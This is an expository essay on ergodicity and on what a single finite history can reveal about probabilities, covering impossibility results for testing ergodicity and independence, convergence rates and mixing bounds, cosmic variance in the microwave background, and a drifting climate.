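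Davidson's case is strongest where a break introduces something new. His INET essay mentions the mortgage-backed securities that sellers advertised before the financial crisis as being as good as cash. Investors could count past defaults on ordinary mortgages, but this new market had no earlier collapses to count. To get a probability from the old records, they had to assume that the new securities would behave like the old loans, and the frequencies in those records could not justify that assumption.

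## Can one history show whether its system is ergodic?

O'Donnell argued that nobody can know whether an economy is ergodic, because ergodicity concerns averages over infinite time and every record is finite. But even an infinite record would not show whether a system is ergodic. The 0.7 coin from the bag gives the same kind of record as a 0.7 coin that was the only coin available, because the two systems differ only in histories that did not happen.

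### Why an infinite record is not enough

Every non-ergodic stationary system is a mixture of ergodic ones, and with probability 1 its history is typical of one of them. Shen and Wirjanto (2015), in *Stationarity as a path property with applications in time series analysis*, prove this as a fact about single sequences, showing that almost every history of any stationary system has the long-run frequencies of an ergodic one.

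It follows that no rule for detecting non-ergodic systems can work. Suppose a rule takes a complete, infinite history and answers "ergodic" or "not ergodic", and that in every ergodic system it wrongly answers "not ergodic" with probability at most 5 per cent. In a mixture, the probability of this answer is the average of its probabilities in the components:

Pr("not ergodic") = ∫ Q("not ergodic") dμ(Q) ≤ 0.05.

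So the rule detects a non-ergodic system at most 5 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the history and answered "not ergodic" at random one time in twenty would do at least as well.

A rule also cannot reliably establish that a system *is* ergodic. Suppose a rule answers "ergodic" at most 5 per cent of the time for any non-ergodic system. Take an ergodic system Q and mix in a 0.1 per cent chance of some other system. The mixture is not ergodic, so the rule answers "ergodic" for it at most 5 per cent of the time. Since Q makes up 99.9 per cent of the mixture, the rule can answer "ergodic" for Q at most 0.05/0.999, or about 5.005 per cent, of the time. We can make the added share as small as we like, so the rule answers "ergodic" for Q at most 5 per cent of the time.

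A single history can have the frequencies of a mixture. Suppose someone tosses the 0.3 coin once and the 0.7 coin once, then each coin twice, then each three times, and so on. The share of heads tends to 0.5 and the share of double heads to 0.29, matching the bag's probabilities. But in any stationary system such histories have total probability 0. Shen and Wirjanto also show how to recognise them. In a typical history of an ergodic system, longer and longer stretches that together cover a fixed share of the time have the same frequencies as the whole. Here, the stretches with the 0.7 coin cover half the time and contain 70 per cent heads. An observer who found this pattern in a single history would have evidence that the system is not stationary, though she cannot learn from one history whether a stationary system is ergodic.

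### Several short histories

Several independent histories might show whether a system is ergodic. If ten people each draw a coin from their own copy of the bag, the chance that they all get the same kind is 1 in 512. Otherwise, their records will show two different frequencies.

Loh (2024), in *Approximation with ergodic processes and testability*, proves that this does not lead to a general test. For any stationary system and any record length, there is a mixing, and therefore ergodic, system that produces the same record with probability as close to 1 as we like. There is also a non-ergodic system that does so. Kieffer published a forerunner of this theorem, for systems with finitely many states, in *On the Approximation of Stationary Measures by Periodic and Ergodic Measures* (1974).

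The machine that has a one-in-a-billion chance of switching coins after each toss is ergodic but imitates the bag. The chance of any switch is below 1 in 100,000 in 10,000 tosses, and still below 1 in 100 across a thousand independent runs of that length. Someone who compares a thousand machines with a thousand bags will therefore almost certainly see no difference. If she collects more data, a machine that switches even more rarely will imitate the bag just as well.

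Loh's definition of a test covers any procedure that takes the first t states and rejects a hypothesis with some probability. The test's *size* is the highest probability of rejection (strictly, the least upper bound) among systems for which the hypothesis is true, and its *power* is the same quantity among systems for which the hypothesis is false. Loh proves that the power never exceeds the size, however long the record is. This holds whether the hypothesis is that the system is ergodic, not ergodic, or mixing, and for any number of independent records of length t. The theorem applies to tests that must work for all stationary systems, so a test can have power greater than its size only if it assumes more than stationarity.

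### Two conclusions

Some authors conclude that one may assume ergodicity without loss of generality. Ryabko writes that "whenever we observe a stationary process, we observe, in fact, a stationary ergodic process". A method that succeeds with probability 1 in every ergodic system also succeeds with probability 1 in every mixture of ergodic systems, so a statistician only needs to prove that it works in the ergodic case.

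This helps anyone who wants only the probabilities within the actual component. It supports the forecasters, Lavis's version of the time-average view, and List and Pivato's reply that an observer is already confined to one component. It counts against Davidson, because non-ergodicity alone would not make an economy's past frequencies misleading.

The assumption can mislead, though. Suppose two coins alternate between heads and tails, and each starts at random, independently of the other. Each coin is ergodic, but the pair is not, because the coins either match on every toss or differ on every toss, and each of these persistent events has probability 1/2. If the observer sees them match every time and assumes that the pair is ergodic, she will conclude that the coins are dependent. That conclusion works for forecasting, since she can always predict one coin from the other, but it is wrong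 as a claim that something connects them, because they started independently and matched by chance.

The same argument also supports the view that nobody can ever know whether the precondition for learning holds. This strengthens O'Donnell's case, because longer economic records would not remove the obstacle. The obstacle applies to Davidson's claim that economies are non-ergodic as much as to the claim that they are ergodic. It is a problem for List and Pivato if they want the probabilities over *all* possible histories and also think that a scientist needs some reason to believe her system is ergodic. It is less of a problem for subjectivists, who treat the weights of the components as the observer's opinions and so don't expect to find them in the record.

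"Can never know" is too strong, however, if it covers every kind of evidence. A person who looks into the bag before the draw knows there are two coins. Physicists know that the hard-ball model of a gas is ergodic because Simányi proved it from the laws of motion. But the proof concerns states of a single energy, and a gas's later behaviour would not show whether it could have had a different energy.

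Loh suggests that the ergodic assumption is also more plausible because ergodic systems form a large set among stationary ones, in the sense of Baire category, while mixing systems form a small set. Here two systems count as close if they agree with high probability over long stretches. But Baire category seems a poor guide to what is probable, since by the same standard most starting positions of a speck in the baker's dough lead to the wrong frequencies.

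### What one can test if the system is ergodic

An observer who assumes ergodicity may still want to test other hypotheses, such as that a coin is fair or that two series are independent. Whether she can depends partly on how much she demands of a test. In the table, a false alarm means rejecting a true hypothesis, and a miss means accepting a false one.

| Standard | What the test must achieve |
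|---|---|
| Uniform | For every α there is a sample size beyond which both errors have probability below α, whichever system produced the data |
| Fixed level | False alarms have probability at most α at every sample size, and with probability 1 there are only finitely many misses |
| Strong | In each system, with probability 1, there are only finitely many errors of either kind |
| Weak | In each system, the probability of error tends to 0 |

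No hypothesis has a test that meets the uniform standard if the alternative includes all other ergodic systems. For the fixed-level standard with finitely many states, *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2009) gives the exact condition for a test to exist. A sequence of systems converges to a limit if the probability of every finite string converges. A test exists if and only if, for every limit of systems satisfying the hypothesis, the limit's ergodic components also satisfy it with probability 1. The hypothesis that a coin is fair and its tosses independent meets this condition because it describes a single ergodic system. The hypothesis that the next state depends on at most the last k states also meets it.

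Ryabko (2017) proved in *Independence clustering (without a matrix)* that no test can reliably tell from one history whether two series are independent. The proof uses two points that move round a circle by the same irrational step, so the gap between them never changes. A simpler version uses two coins that alternate between heads and tails, except that on each toss each coin has a small probability ε of repeating its last face, independently of the other coin. The pair is ergodic and the coins are independent, so a test at the 5 per cent level may answer "dependent" at most 5 per cent of the time.

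For any number of tosses n, we can choose ε small enough that neither coin is likely to repeat a face in n tosses. The coins then match throughout in about half of all records, so the test can return "dependent" for at most about 10 per cent of those matching records. But two coins that alternate perfectly and always match form an ergodic system in which the coins are dependent. Their records look the same as the matching records above, so at every sample size the test misses this dependence at least about 90 per cent of the time.

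Ryabko left open whether a test could meet the strong standard, which allows more false alarms early on. Yao (2026) proved in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* that no test can meet even the weak standard. If a test's probability of detecting dependence tends to 1 for every dependent ergodic pair, then for some independent ergodic pair its false-alarm probability keeps returning to about 1/2 or more.

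Yao's proof uses long cycles of digits. For example, one cycle might have 10,007 digits and another 10,009. Each alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, … except where its end meets its beginning, and each starts at a random point. Over ten steps, both almost always alternate perfectly, and in nearly half of all cases they match throughout. The two are still independent, and because their lengths have no common factor, the pair passes through every combination of positions, which makes it ergodic.

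Yao starts with a dependent pair and lets n be the number of steps the test needs to detect the dependence with near certainty. Yao then replaces the source of the dependence with two independent cycles much longer than n, and the test still returns "dependent" nearly half the time. Yao repeats this with longer and longer cycles, each appearing in the record so rarely that it hardly affects the results at earlier sample sizes.

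The difference between the weak and strong standards matters to an observer with one history. If her chance of error on day n is 1/n, independently of other days, that chance tends to 0, but with probability 1 she will never stop making errors. *Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability* (Yao, 2026) constructs two families of ergodic systems that a weak test can tell apart but no strong test can. With a weak test for these families, she would probably be right on any particular late day, but no method could guarantee that she would eventually stop making errors.

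Yao's *Uniform Testability Implies Asymmetric Testability* (2026) shows how to turn a uniform test into a fixed-level one. The tester starts by accepting the hypothesis, then consults the uniform test only on certain dates, keeping each answer until the next date. The tester chooses the dates so that the probabilities of error are at most α/4, α/8, α/16 and so on. The chance of any error from the first date onwards is then at most α/2.

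Independence *within* one series is easier to test. Yao reports that Morvai and Weiss found a strong test of whether the states of an ergodic series are independent with fixed probabilities. Khaleghi and Lugosi's *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives another. Their test estimates how strongly the states depend on one another and accepts independence if the estimate is below a threshold that shrinks to 0.

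Ryabko's criterion helps explain the difference between the two problems. If a sequence of coins, each with independent tosses and a fixed bias, approaches a limit, the limit is also a coin of this kind. But a sequence of independent *pairs* can approach a mixture of dependent pairs, as the alternating coins do.

The strong tests would almost certainly settle on "independent" if applied to tosses from the bag. That answer is correct for the coin in the observer's hand but not for the bag as a whole.

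### Tests of ergodicity in practice

Economists do test for ergodicity. Ian Domowitz and Mahmoud El-Gamal published two papers on such tests, in 1993 and 2001. Loh explains that the tests apply to Markovian series, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and that the user must draw several independent runs.

Suppose an observer knows that the weather has only two states, wet and dry, and that the probability of moving from each to the other is the same on every date and in every possible history. If she sees a wet day, a dry day and another wet day, she knows that both changes are possible. If the system is also stationary, these three days are enough to show that it is ergodic. But this conclusion depends mainly on the premise that the same probabilities hold in every possible history. If each history's probabilities were instead drawn at random from several different climates,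 the Markov assumption would be false for the system as a whole, and her record could not show this.

The Markov assumption alone does not let an observer detect every failure of ergodicity. If she watches the two-headed coin, she sees only heads and learns nothing about what would follow a tail. She needs runs from other starting points. An economist can get these by restarting a computer simulation, but she cannot restart an actual economy. Even with many runs, a system that changes state once in a billion steps will look like one that never changes, unless the runs are very long.

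*Ergodicity detection algorithms* (Süzen, 2025) proposes a more direct procedure. The user specifies the possible states and the rules of motion, calculates the ensemble average of some quantity, and simulates many trajectories. If the gap between the time average and the ensemble average falls below a chosen tolerance, the system has reached what Süzen calls an "ergodic regime".

Süzen tried this on strings of randomly drawn symbols, using 40 trajectories of 120,000 draws each and repeating the exercise 70 times. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. One would expect this of independent draws, for which the law of large numbers guarantees that the two averages agree. The procedure can be used to check how quickly a simulation's averages settle down, but it doesn't help an observer of the climate or the world economy, who would need to know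 the ensemble average first.

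## How long must a history be?

Even if an observer assumes that her weather is ergodic, the share of wet days in her 10,000 days of records may differ from the probability of a wet day. Birkhoff's theorem gives no bound on this difference, because it concerns only the limit as the number of days goes to infinity.

### A system that rarely switches

Suppose a system has two states, red and blue, and is equally likely to start in either. At each step it switches to the other state with probability e and otherwise stays where it is. If e is strictly between 0 and 1, the system is mixing and therefore ergodic, so in almost every history it spends half its time in each state.

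When e is small, successive observations are usually the same, so a long record contains much less information than its length suggests. We can measure this by scoring red as +1 and blue as −1. The product of two successive scores is +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, so its average is 1 − 2e. Switches at different steps are independent, so the average product of scores k steps apart, which is their correlation ρ(k), is (1 − 2e)ᵏ.

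John D. Cook's *Effective sample size for MCMC* (2017) gives the usual formula for converting n correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + 2[ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …]).

The 2 is there because each observation has one neighbour k steps before it and another k steps after it, and the variance of the average includes its covariance with both. (The formula suits long records, in which few observations lack a neighbour on one side.) In the two-state system the correlations add up to (1 − 2e)/2e, so n observations are worth

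n × e/(1 − e)

independent ones.

With e = 0.001, 10,000 observations are therefore about as informative as 10 independent ones. The system switches only about ten times in that record, so the observer sees about eleven long stretches of one colour or the other. The standard error of the observed share, which is the typical size of its error, is 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. If she treated her observations as independent, she would calculate 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, which is more than 30 times too small.

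Correlation reduces the effective sample size far less in the crude weather model. It halves with each day of separation, so the formula divides n by 1 + 2(1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 3. If the model is right, 10,000 days give about as precise an estimate of the share of wet days as 3,300 independent days would, with a standard error of about 0.0085.

If e = 0.0001 and the observer has only 1,000 observations, the system has 999 chances to switch, and the probability that it never does is 0.9999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.905. So about 90 per cent of such records show only one colour, and red's share in them is 0 or 1 even though its probability is 1/2. If e = 0, every record shows only one colour, however long it is, and the system is not ergodic.

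A system with e = 0.0001 is ergodic, just as one with e = 0.5 is, but someone with only 1,000 observations of it is in almost the same position as if e were 0. How much she can learn depends roughly on n × e, the number of switches she can expect to see. Whether the system is ergodic does matter if she can keep watching, since a million observations would bring the standard error down to 0.05 when e = 0.0001, and no number would help when e = 0. But few people can make their record a thousand times longer, and for the rest, the speed of switching may well matter more than whether the system is ergodic.

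A non-ergodic system can be easier to learn from than an ergodic one. After 10,000 tosses of the 0.7 coin from the bag, the observer's estimate of its bias has a standard error of about 0.005.

### No general rate of convergence

The two-state system rules out a margin of error that holds for all ergodic systems. For any n, we can choose e so small that a record of n observations has a 99 per cent chance of showing no switch. Nearly every observer's estimate is then wrong by 1/2.

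Even when the system is fixed, no single rate of convergence holds for every quantity. Krengel (1978), in *On the speed of convergence in the ergodic theorem*, considered reversible ergodic systems whose states fill the interval from 0 to 1. Krengel proved that for any such system and any sequence of margins that shrinks to 0, however slowly, some continuous quantity has time averages that converge more slowly than those margins. Ryzhikov (2022), in *Slow convergences of the ergodic averages*, gives the version for events, in which the frequency of some event converges more slowly than the margins.

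*Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages* (Ryzhikov, 2025) gives a construction that shows how this can happen. It starts with a quantity whose time average after N steps is close to its ensemble average in almost every history. In the simplest case, the quantity is always 1. The construction then changes the quantity to 0 during stretches of time that are each much longer than N steps and together take up 2 per cent of all time. The ensemble average drops to 0.98, but almost nobody who watches for N steps records that value, because they are almost certainly either outside these stretches the whole time, and record an average of 1, or inside one the whole time, and record 0. Repeating the step with smaller shares and much longer stretches makes such errors recur forever, at later and later times. Ryzhikov adds that an error can stay nearly constant from N steps up to N to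 the power of Nᴺ, which has about ten billion digits if N is 10.

These quantities are contrived, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary ones converge slowly. *The full diapason of convergence rates of Birkhoff averages for ergodic flows* (2026) shows that in an ergodic system with continuous time, the error can shrink at any rate from roughly 1/t to as slowly as we like, depending on the quantity. The error for the strictly alternating coin shrinks at the fast end of this range, since after n tosses its share of heads is within 1/(2n) of one half.

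According to *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007), if a computer can calculate an ergodic system's rule and probabilities, and also the quantity of interest, it can in principle calculate a bound on the rate of convergence too. But someone who can specify the system in that much detail could calculate the probability directly, so the bound doesn't help observers who have to count because they don't know the system.

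### Error bounds from mixing

Mixing in its basic form doesn't supply a rate either. In the scotch-and-water example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the drink only has to approach an even mixture in the limit, however long the stirring takes. To get a margin of error, statisticians measure how much dependence remains after m steps. One common measure is

α(m) = the largest value of |Pr(U and V) − Pr(U) × Pr(V)|,

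where U is any event about the system up to some time and V is any event about what happens m or more steps later. (Strictly, α(m) is the least upper bound of these values.)

Suppose the observer counts wet days. The covariance between wetness today and wetness m days from now is Pr(wet on both days) − Pr(wet)², which cannot exceed α(m). The variance of wetness on a single day is at most 1/4. Write ‖α‖ for the sum α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … The variance of the share of wet days over t days is then at most (1/4 + 2‖α‖)/t. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a variance to limit the chance of a large error, gives

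Pr(the share is wrong by ε or more) ≤ (1/4 + 2‖α‖) / (tε²).

Khaleghi and Lugosi, in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, use a bound of this kind for patterns of any length. (They write it as 4‖α‖/(tε²), which needs an additional term for m = 0. For independent tosses ‖α‖ is 0, and the frequency can still be wrong.)

In the two-state system, α(m) is (1 − 2e)ᵐ/4 when e is at most 1/2. If the observer wants to be 95 per cent sure that her share is within 0.1 of the probability, the bound requires 500 observations when e = 1/2 (a fair coin), about 500,000 when e = 0.001, and about 5 million when e = 0.0001. When e = 0, α(m) is 1/4 at every distance, so the sum is infinite and no record is long enough. Chebyshev's inequality often overstates the length needed, but the length actually required still grows in proportion to 1/e when e is small.

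Mixing is sufficient but not necessary for a useful error bound. The strictly alternating coin never mixes, so its ‖α‖ is also infinite, yet its share of heads converges about as fast as any average can.

### Estimating mixing from one history

The bound only helps someone who knows ‖α‖ or an upper limit for it. Khaleghi and Lugosi show that an observer can estimate this sum from the same single history. They assume that the system is stationary and ergodic and has real-valued states, but not that it mixes. Their estimate converges to ‖α‖ with probability 1 if the sum is finite and grows without limit if it is infinite. To estimate α(m) for a particular m, they also assume that the sum is finite.

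The method divides the range of the states into small cells and the record into blocks. For every pair of earlier and later events expressible in these cells, it compares the frequency with which both occur with the product of their separate frequencies, and it keeps the largest gap. The cells become finer and the blocks longer as the record grows. The reliability of these frequencies depends on ‖α‖, which the observer is trying to find. Khaleghi and Lugosi therefore test candidate values one at a time, returning to each infinitely often. A candidate passes if the raw estimate does not exceed it by more than a small margin, and the final estimate is the smallest candidate that passed its latest test.

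This result is impressive given its weak assumptions, but it doesn't say how long a history must be. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, point out that it can only describe the limit, because no rate of convergence holds for stationary ergodic systems in general. The constants in the proof are also enormous. For blocks of only ten binary outcomes, the error bound contains a factor of 2¹⁰²⁹, which has 310 digits.

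A finite record can make a system that mixes extremely slowly look as if it had no dependence. In the two-state system with e = 0.0001, the true value of ‖α‖ is about 1,250, but 90 per cent of records with 1,000 observations show one colour throughout. In such a record every event has frequency 0 or 1, so all the gaps are 0 and the raw estimate of ‖α‖ is 0, which is the correct value for independent tosses.

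Khaleghi and Lugosi left open whether the same could be done for a stricter measure, φ(m), the largest amount by which learning an earlier event can change the probability of a later one. A finite sum of these coefficients would give much tighter error bounds, but they are hard to estimate because the earlier event may be so rare that the record hardly contains it. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, solved the problem by ignoring events whose observed frequency is below a cutoff and lowering the cutoff as the record grows, though this guarantee too holds only in the limit.

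With stronger assumptions, we can say how quickly estimates converge. Grünewälder and Khaleghi study Markov systems whose dependence dies away exponentially. With finitely many states, the expected error in estimating the dependence at a given distance shrinks like log(n)/√n. But the user must already know a lower limit on how fast the dependence dies away.

*Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) removes that requirement for Markov systems that have finitely many states and are reversible, meaning that a long record would have the same probability if played backwards. It constructs a confidence interval from the record alone for the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until the system's state barely depends on where it started. This interval can be very wide. After 1,000 observations without a switch, the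 observer of the two-state system can be 95 per cent confident that e is below about 0.003, since a larger e would produce no switches less than 5 per cent of the time. But she cannot rule out any smaller value of e, so she has no upper limit on the mixing time.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this sort of problem. If one of two states may have a probability as low as one in a million, nobody can reliably estimate the speed of mixing from fewer than 250,000 observations, because the record may not contain the rare state. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, reach a similar conclusion about the time a system takes to forget a typical starting state. In one of their hard cases, the system has two groups of states, stays in the same state on most steps, and rarely changes groups. They show that the history an observer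 needs grows in proportion to the mixing time, and quadruples if she wants to halve the relative error. She therefore can't find out that a system mixes slowly without a record that is long relative to the system's mixing time.

### Why long patterns are harder

Even when a system mixes instantly, an observer can learn some of its probabilities much sooner than others. A million tosses of a fair coin are enough to estimate the probability of heads with a standard error of 0.0005. They also contain each of the 1,024 patterns of length 10 about 980 times, enough to estimate the probability of a typical pattern to within a few per cent. But there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of length 20, and a million tosses have only 999,981 places where one can begin, so each pattern appears slightly less than once on average. Nearly 40 per cent of them never appear, and an observer who relied on counting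 would give these a probability of 0.

Each toss added to a pattern's length doubles the number of possible patterns, so she would need about a billion tosses to see patterns of length 20 as often as she now sees patterns of length 10. Shields (1997), in *String Matching Bounds via Coding*, cites the general rule that in n independent draws, the length of the longest block that occurs at least twice is proportional to the logarithm of n. For a million fair tosses, that length is about 40, because there are roughly 500 billion pairs of starting points and the chance that a given pair matches for 40 tosses is about one in a trillion.

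At any given time, the observer has useful frequencies only for short patterns. For example, a forecaster who wants the probability of rain given the last 20 days of weather may not find that exact sequence in her records.

### Learning a system as a whole

An observer might want to learn the whole system at once, including its behaviour over very long stretches. Ornstein and Weiss (1990), in *How Sampling Reveals a Process*, asked when this is possible. After each observation, the observer must guess which process produced the data, and her guesses must converge to the true process.

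The distance between two processes here is how often their states differ when the processes run side by side, matched as closely as possible while keeping the pair stationary. Coins that land heads with probabilities 0.50 and 0.52 are 0.02 apart. One random number between 0 and 1 can decide both tosses if the first coin lands heads when the number is below 0.50 and the second when it is below 0.52, so the coins differ only when the number falls between those values. A coin that alternates perfectly and one that repeats its last face once in a million tosses are 1/2 apart. Their short patterns are almost identical, but each repetition changes whether the coins are in step, so in the long run they disagree half the time however we match them.

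Ornstein and Weiss found a single guessing scheme that converges in this demanding sense for every Bernoulli process. *How sampling reveals a process* defines Bernoulli processes as the limits of Markov processes in which the next state depends on the last k states and which remain ergodic when observed only at every second step, every third step and so on. The crude weather model is a Bernoulli process, but the strictly alternating coin is not, because every second toss gives the same face.

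They also proved that the Bernoulli processes are, in a certain sense, the largest class for which such a scheme exists. Outside it, no effective scheme can even decide whether two processes are different. So an observer can eventually learn the probability of each finite pattern in any ergodic system, but she needs a much stronger condition to learn the system as a whole. Even under that condition, she does not know when to stop collecting data, because the Bernoulli class includes the two-state system for every e strictly between 0 and 1. However long her record is, some of these systems would probably not have switched yet.

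## Do the universe and the climate meet the condition?

Cosmologists cannot learn the universe's probabilities by watching it for a long time, so they count across space instead. The universe has been expanding and cooling for nearly 14 billion years, which means it is not stationary, since its probabilities change over time. *Probing the Large-Scale Homogeneity of the Universe with Galaxy Redshift Surveys* notes that ergodicity in cosmology concerns how matter is spread over space at one moment, whereas in the physics of gases it concerns change over time.

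### Averages over regions of space

According to the leading theory, galaxies grew from tiny quantum fluctuations that arose during inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. The theory gives probabilities for different patterns of matter, not the position of any particular galaxy. Cosmologists use these probabilities to calculate ensemble averages over possible universes, then compare them with averages over the volume of the one universe they can observe. Mukherjee and Räsänen (2026), in *Cosmic variance and ergodicity in finite systems with correlations*, say that cosmologists usually justify this comparison by assuming ergodicity, and rarely prove it or work out how large the error could be.

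The step relies on *statistical homogeneity*, the spatial counterpart of stationarity, which means that the probabilities are the same at every place. Matter can still be very unevenly spread, as long as a cluster of galaxies was equally likely to form anywhere. Homogeneity ensures that volume averages are correct on average over all possible universes, but they may still be wrong in a single universe. If chance had fixed one density, high or low, for the whole of space, a survey of all space would find only that density, just as someone with the two-headed coin sees only heads.

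Cosmologists therefore also assume that correlations fade with distance. *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018) presents a theorem by Steven Weinberg for this case. If the correlations fade fast enough, widely separated regions behave almost like independent universes, and the typical difference between the average over a ball of radius R and the ensemble average shrinks at least as fast as

R^(−3/2).

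The exponent comes from the number of nearly independent regions, which grows in proportion to R³. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so doubling the radius cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. The spatiotemporal ergodic theorem that List and Pivato use gives no such rate.

As with the coin from the bag, a survey can reveal only the probabilities within one ergodic component. If the early fluctuations could have been twice as strong everywhere, cosmologists cannot learn how probable that was. They mostly avoid the problem by treating the strength as a constant to be measured.

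### The limits of the visible region

Weinberg's theorem concerns larger and larger volumes, but we can observe only a finite one, because light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach the Earth. *Statistical Properties of Cosmological Fluctuations* therefore argues that cosmologists need something closer to the *fair sample hypothesis*, which concerns finite patches, rather than ergodicity, which concerns an infinite domain. In the version in *Large-Scale Structure of the Universe and Cosmological Perturbation Theory*, the visible part of the universe is typical of the whole and contains enough well-separated regions to serve as independent samples. This could fail if space closed up on itself in an unusual way, because two regions that look far apart might then be the same region.

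Whether there are enough regions depends on the size of the structures being studied. The visible universe contains a vast number of separate regions large enough to hold a cluster of galaxies, but very few large enough to hold a structure half as wide as the visible universe.

Mukherjee and Räsänen calculate how much this matters for the *two-point correlation*, which measures how strongly the densities at two places a given distance apart tend to rise and fall together. Averaging over a region about the size of the visible universe gives a typical error of 1 per cent of the correlation for places about 300 million light years apart. The error first exceeds 100 per cent at about 580 million light years and stays above 100 per cent at all separations beyond about 1.8 billion light years.

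The error hardly changes with distance, but the correlation becomes so weak that the error is large relative to it. At 580 million light years the correlation passes through zero, which makes the relative error infinite even if the error is tiny. Mukherjee and Räsänen suggest that it might be more informative there to compare the error with the measurement uncertainty. Their calculation still shows that one universe can be an excellent source of probabilities for small structures but a poor one for the largest.

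They also find that ergodicity is easier to establish for some quantities than for others. The correlations of matter density fade quickly enough with distance for Weinberg's theorem to apply. The early fluctuations in the curvature of space, from which the density variations grew, are slightly stronger at larger scales, up to the largest anyone can observe. Whether their correlations fade fast enough depends on how the fluctuations behave at scales larger than the visible universe.

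### Cosmic variance in the microwave background

The cosmic microwave background is radiation released about 370,000 years after the Big Bang that reaches the Earth from every direction. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky. Cosmologists describe these variations as a sum of patterns, grouped by a whole number l called the *multipole*. Patterns with multipole l vary over angles of roughly 180/l degrees, so l = 2 covers the broadest variations that cosmologists normally analyse and l = 1000 covers details smaller than the full moon.

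For each l there are 2l + 1 independent patterns, and the sky contains some amount of each, which we can write as a number a_lm. The theory predicts C_l, the ensemble average of |a_lm|², which is the same for all the patterns with a given l if no direction in the sky is special. An observer estimates it by averaging over the patterns in the one sky she has:

Ĉ_l = (sum of |a_lm|² over the 2l + 1 patterns) / (2l + 1).

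Suppose the temperature variations are *Gaussian*, meaning that they follow the bell curve, jointly as well as at each point. Then Ĉ_l/C_l is an average of 2l + 1 independent numbers, each the square of a standard bell-curve variable, with mean 1 and variance 2. The variance of the average is 2/(2l + 1), and the relative uncertainty is

√(2/(2l + 1)).

At l = 2 this is √(2/5), or about 63 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent at l = 100 and about 3 per cent at l = 1000. Cosmologists call it *cosmic variance*. A better telescope can't reduce it, because the sky supplies only five numbers at l = 2. *The information content of galaxy surveys* (2014) calls it a fundamental limitation, since overcoming it would require observing several universes.

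Here the observer relies on rotations of the sky instead of shifts in time. A Gaussian sky is not ergodic under rotations. Rotating the sky changes the individual coefficients a_lm but not Ĉ_l, so no rotation can change whether Ĉ_2 is greater than C_2. The probability that it is greater is about 0.42, whereas ergodicity would require any event unaffected by rotation to have probability 0 or 1.

An observer billions of light years away would see a different sky and measure a different Ĉ_2. Cosmologists therefore sometimes say that cosmic variance arises because we observe from only one place. *General and consistent statistics for cosmological observations* (2019) supports a version of this, since under homogeneity and the ergodic hypothesis the variance across observers' positions equals the variance across universes. Mukherjee and Räsänen object that the usual formula describes variation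 between possible universes, and that the two kinds of variation differ in a finite region. They calculate that averaging the skies seen from all over a region the size of the visible universe would still leave an error of 10 to 100 per cent for most angles above 12 degrees. Observing from more places would reduce the error, but making it small would require a region much larger than the visible universe.

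### Random fields on a sphere

The uncertainty shrinks at higher l only because each finer scale supplies more independent numbers. Marinucci and Peccati (2009), in *Ergodicity and Gaussianity for Spherical Random Fields*, asked whether this also happens without the Gaussian assumption. They call a random field on a sphere *high-frequency ergodic* if

the ensemble average of (Ĉ_l/C_l − 1)² → 0 as l grows.

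This property means that an observer who sees one fixed sky in more and more detail eventually has a small relative error. It is different from ergodicity under rotations.

The cosmic variance formula shows that Gaussian fields have the property, but other fields may not. In a simple case based on one of Marinucci and Peccati's examples, we take a single pattern at each l, give it a random strength, and turn the whole sky to a random orientation, so that no direction is special. The 2l + 1 numbers at each l all come from one random strength, so having more of them doesn't improve the estimate. If the squared strength is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its average, the observer's estimate is wrong by 50 per cent at every scale.

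Their main result concerns fields made by squaring a Gaussian field. The squared field is high-frequency ergodic if the strength C_l of the original field falls off exponentially as l grows, but not if it falls off only as a power of l. In the power-law case, cosmic variance never shrinks to zero. Squaring multiplies the broad patterns by the fine ones, so in this case the strength of the fine detail depends on how strong a few broad patterns happened to be, and the observer has only one draw of those.

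The simplest models of inflation predict fluctuations that are very nearly Gaussian, and the measured background fits this well, so the result is no reason to distrust existing estimates. It does show that the 3 per cent uncertainty at l = 1000 depends on a physical theory as well as on a symmetry. Marinucci and Peccati also mention that if the field has no special directions and is not Gaussian, the numbers a_lm cannot be independent samples.

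### The weak signal at large angles

Satellite maps show weaker temperature variations at the largest angles than the standard cosmological model predicts, and cosmologists disagree about whether this needs an explanation. Suppose the measured strength at l = 2 is a fifth of the predicted value. If the field is Gaussian and the prediction is right, the five random numbers that determine this strength will give a value at least this low about 4 per cent of the time. Someone who suspects new physics can point out that this is fairly unlikely, and that points far apart on the sky also show surprisingly little correlation. Those who think it is chance can reply that any sky has many features one could examine, and a few will look odd if chosen after seeing the map.

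Cosmologists can't settle this by observing another sky, as one could test a possibly biased coin by tossing it again. A more precise map of the same temperatures would give almost the same five numbers. But they can look for other measurements that a proposed explanation would affect, such as the polarisation of the radiation.

### A climate that drifts

The climate has a kind of time symmetry if outside influences on it are constant or repeat every year. Scientists can account for the seasons by comparing the same date in different years. But rising greenhouse gas levels break the symmetry. Summer weather has different probabilities at 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 320, so an average over a record that includes both mixes two climates.

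Climate scientists traditionally average over 30 years. If the temperature is rising steadily by 0.02 °C a year, the average of the last 30 years describes the climate of about 15 years ago and is 0.3 °C too low for today. Centring the 30 years on the date of interest would remove this error, but for the present, half of those years haven't happened yet. Even with centring, the spread of the data would overstate how much temperatures vary from year to year, because it includes the trend.

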